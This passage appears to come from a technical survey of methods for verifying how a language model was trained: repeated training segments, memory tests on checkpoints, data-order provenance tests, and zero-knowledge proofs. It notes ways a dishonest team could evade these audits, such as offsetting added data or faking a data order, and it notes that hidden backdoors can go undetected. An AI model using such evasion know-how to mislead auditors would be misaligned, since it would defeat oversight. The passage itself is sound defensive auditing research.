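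An auditor cannot test secretly added documents, because they aren't in the log. The memory test showed no difference when Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind. Both additions changed the weights by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment then revealed the difference. But a team could leave out an equal amount of approved data to keep the size of the change normal. Choi and colleagues say their protocol misses small additions of data and hidden backdoors. The example's 10 million tokens are 0.01% of the run, well below any addition they tested. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

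### Traces of the data order in a finished model

Choi and colleagues need the checkpoints, but the final weights also contain some evidence of the data order, because later documents affect them slightly more. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence to test whether one model derives from another. The test measures how well the suspect model predicts each document in a sample of the original developer's training data, then calculates the correlation with the order in which the original model was trained on them.

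If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation, apart from chance, so the test can give the exact risk of a false accusation. The correlations in related models are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear with enough documents. Comparing the suspect model with an unrelated one removes much of the noise and reduces the text required to about a tenth.

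The researchers tested more than 40 models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another open family. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most one in 100 million. Three of the clearest failures were small models whose quality had dropped sharply during fine-tuning. The researchers could also still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training.

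Kuditipudi and colleagues also found a real training record that was probably false. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers commonly use to study how training works, was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. Its weights instead matched the data order of the version with duplicates, with a 10⁻⁶⁰ probability of matching by chance. Nobody had an obvious reason to lie about this, so it was presumably a mistake. The test detected it without access to any launcher's log.

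In the example, the same test could reveal that the team had copied another developer's model, if that developer supplied its data order. The test takes little computing. One H100 would need about three minutes to run a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens, the amount the researchers used for OLMo.

The customer could also test the final weights against the data order in the team's own log. A dishonest team might sort the documents by how well the finished model predicts them and claim to have trained in that order. The team could not choose the order freely if it had to come from Choi and colleagues' seed. Even then, a match would not rule out the unapproved documents, because the other 99.99% of the data would still be in the right order.

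### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs, could cover every training step. The training data would stay private, and the public inputs would be the hash of the starting weights, a description of the training program and a commitment to the dataset. The proof establishes that running the program on batches from that dataset produces weights with the stated hash. In SLSA's notation, it ties *P* directly to *h*(*Y*), and a single batch from outside the dataset would make a valid proof practically impossible to produce. As with AIBoMGen's dataset hashes, the customer would still have to know the correct commitment for corpus A, because a proof for a folder that included the extra file would also be valid.

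The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for Kaizen, a 2024 system, to prove one training step on 16 images for a simplified image model with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per step, proving 25,000 steps would take 260 days, even with tiny batches and a model 700 times smaller than the example's.

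In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) reduce the work by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They report that each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove at 2,048 tokens. Their system combines the proofs for all steps into one file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in less than 0.2 seconds. It replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, and these increased perplexity by 2% to 3%.

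These times are far shorter than Kaizen's, even though the proof also has to cover calculations in the frozen part of a language model, so an independent replication would be valuable. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, proofs for 100 billion tokens would take one machine about 26 years. Many machines could share the work, but this estimate is for training only the small added matrices, whereas the example team trained all 7 billion weights.

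Liang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation of proving training by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model achieves on it. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For text of 512 tokens, proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could confirm a claim about the quality of a model whose weights are secret. The customer in the example has the weights and can run the test directly, but the result would show nothing about how the team trained the model.

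### Which false claims each method could expose

The table shows the methods applied to three claims in the example record, assuming that the team has committed to its log and that the customer or an auditor knows the correct hashes for corpus A.

| Method | "We trained the model from scratch" | "We used the approved settings" | "We used only corpus A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 20 of 100 segments | Very likely to expose a copied model | Exposes changes that affect many segments | At most a 20% chance if the documents are in one segment |
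| Choi and colleagues' memory tests | Expose invented checkpoints | Little direct evidence | Miss an addition this small |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' order test | Exposes a copy if the original developer supplies its data order | No evidence | Can expose the wrong version of a dataset, but not a small addition |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Exposes a copy if the proof starts from random weights | Covers every step | Covers every step, but costs too much at this size |
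| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The checks work best against someone who copied a model and claims to have trained it, a claim that the platform's records could not settle. A job that spent its 46 hours on meaningless calculations could not easily produce 100 checkpoints that each follow from the one before. Trusted hardware could cover every step with much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof, provided that nobody had forged its reports.

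Nobody seems to have measured how well auditors can detect small amounts of unapproved data in training runs for models with about 7 billion parameters on 64 or more GPUs. To test this, researchers could train several such models using ordinary launchers. In some runs, they would secretly replace part of the data in one segment, from 5% down to 1% or less. In others, they would spread the same amount over the whole run. Separate auditors, working on different GPUs and with only the committed logs and the approved data, would then try to find the false segments.

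The experiment would also have to measure false alarms. With fixed settings, Su and colleagues' system rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals. If the rate were 0.5% for each of the example's segments and errors were independent, an honest team would have almost a 10% chance of failing at least one of 20 repeats. An auditor would therefore need a second test, perhaps on the original type of GPU, before accusing anyone.

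If auditors could reliably detect 1% unapproved data in a segment, and almost never rejected an honest segment, a committed log from an ordinary launcher would be good evidence about the training data, even though the team wrote it. The main remaining gap would be that some segments were never repeated, and a customer could close it by paying for more repeats. If auditors could not tell a 1% change from rounding differences, repeating all 100 segments would not help. The log could then support claims about the scale and settings of the run, but not the claim that the team used only corpus A.
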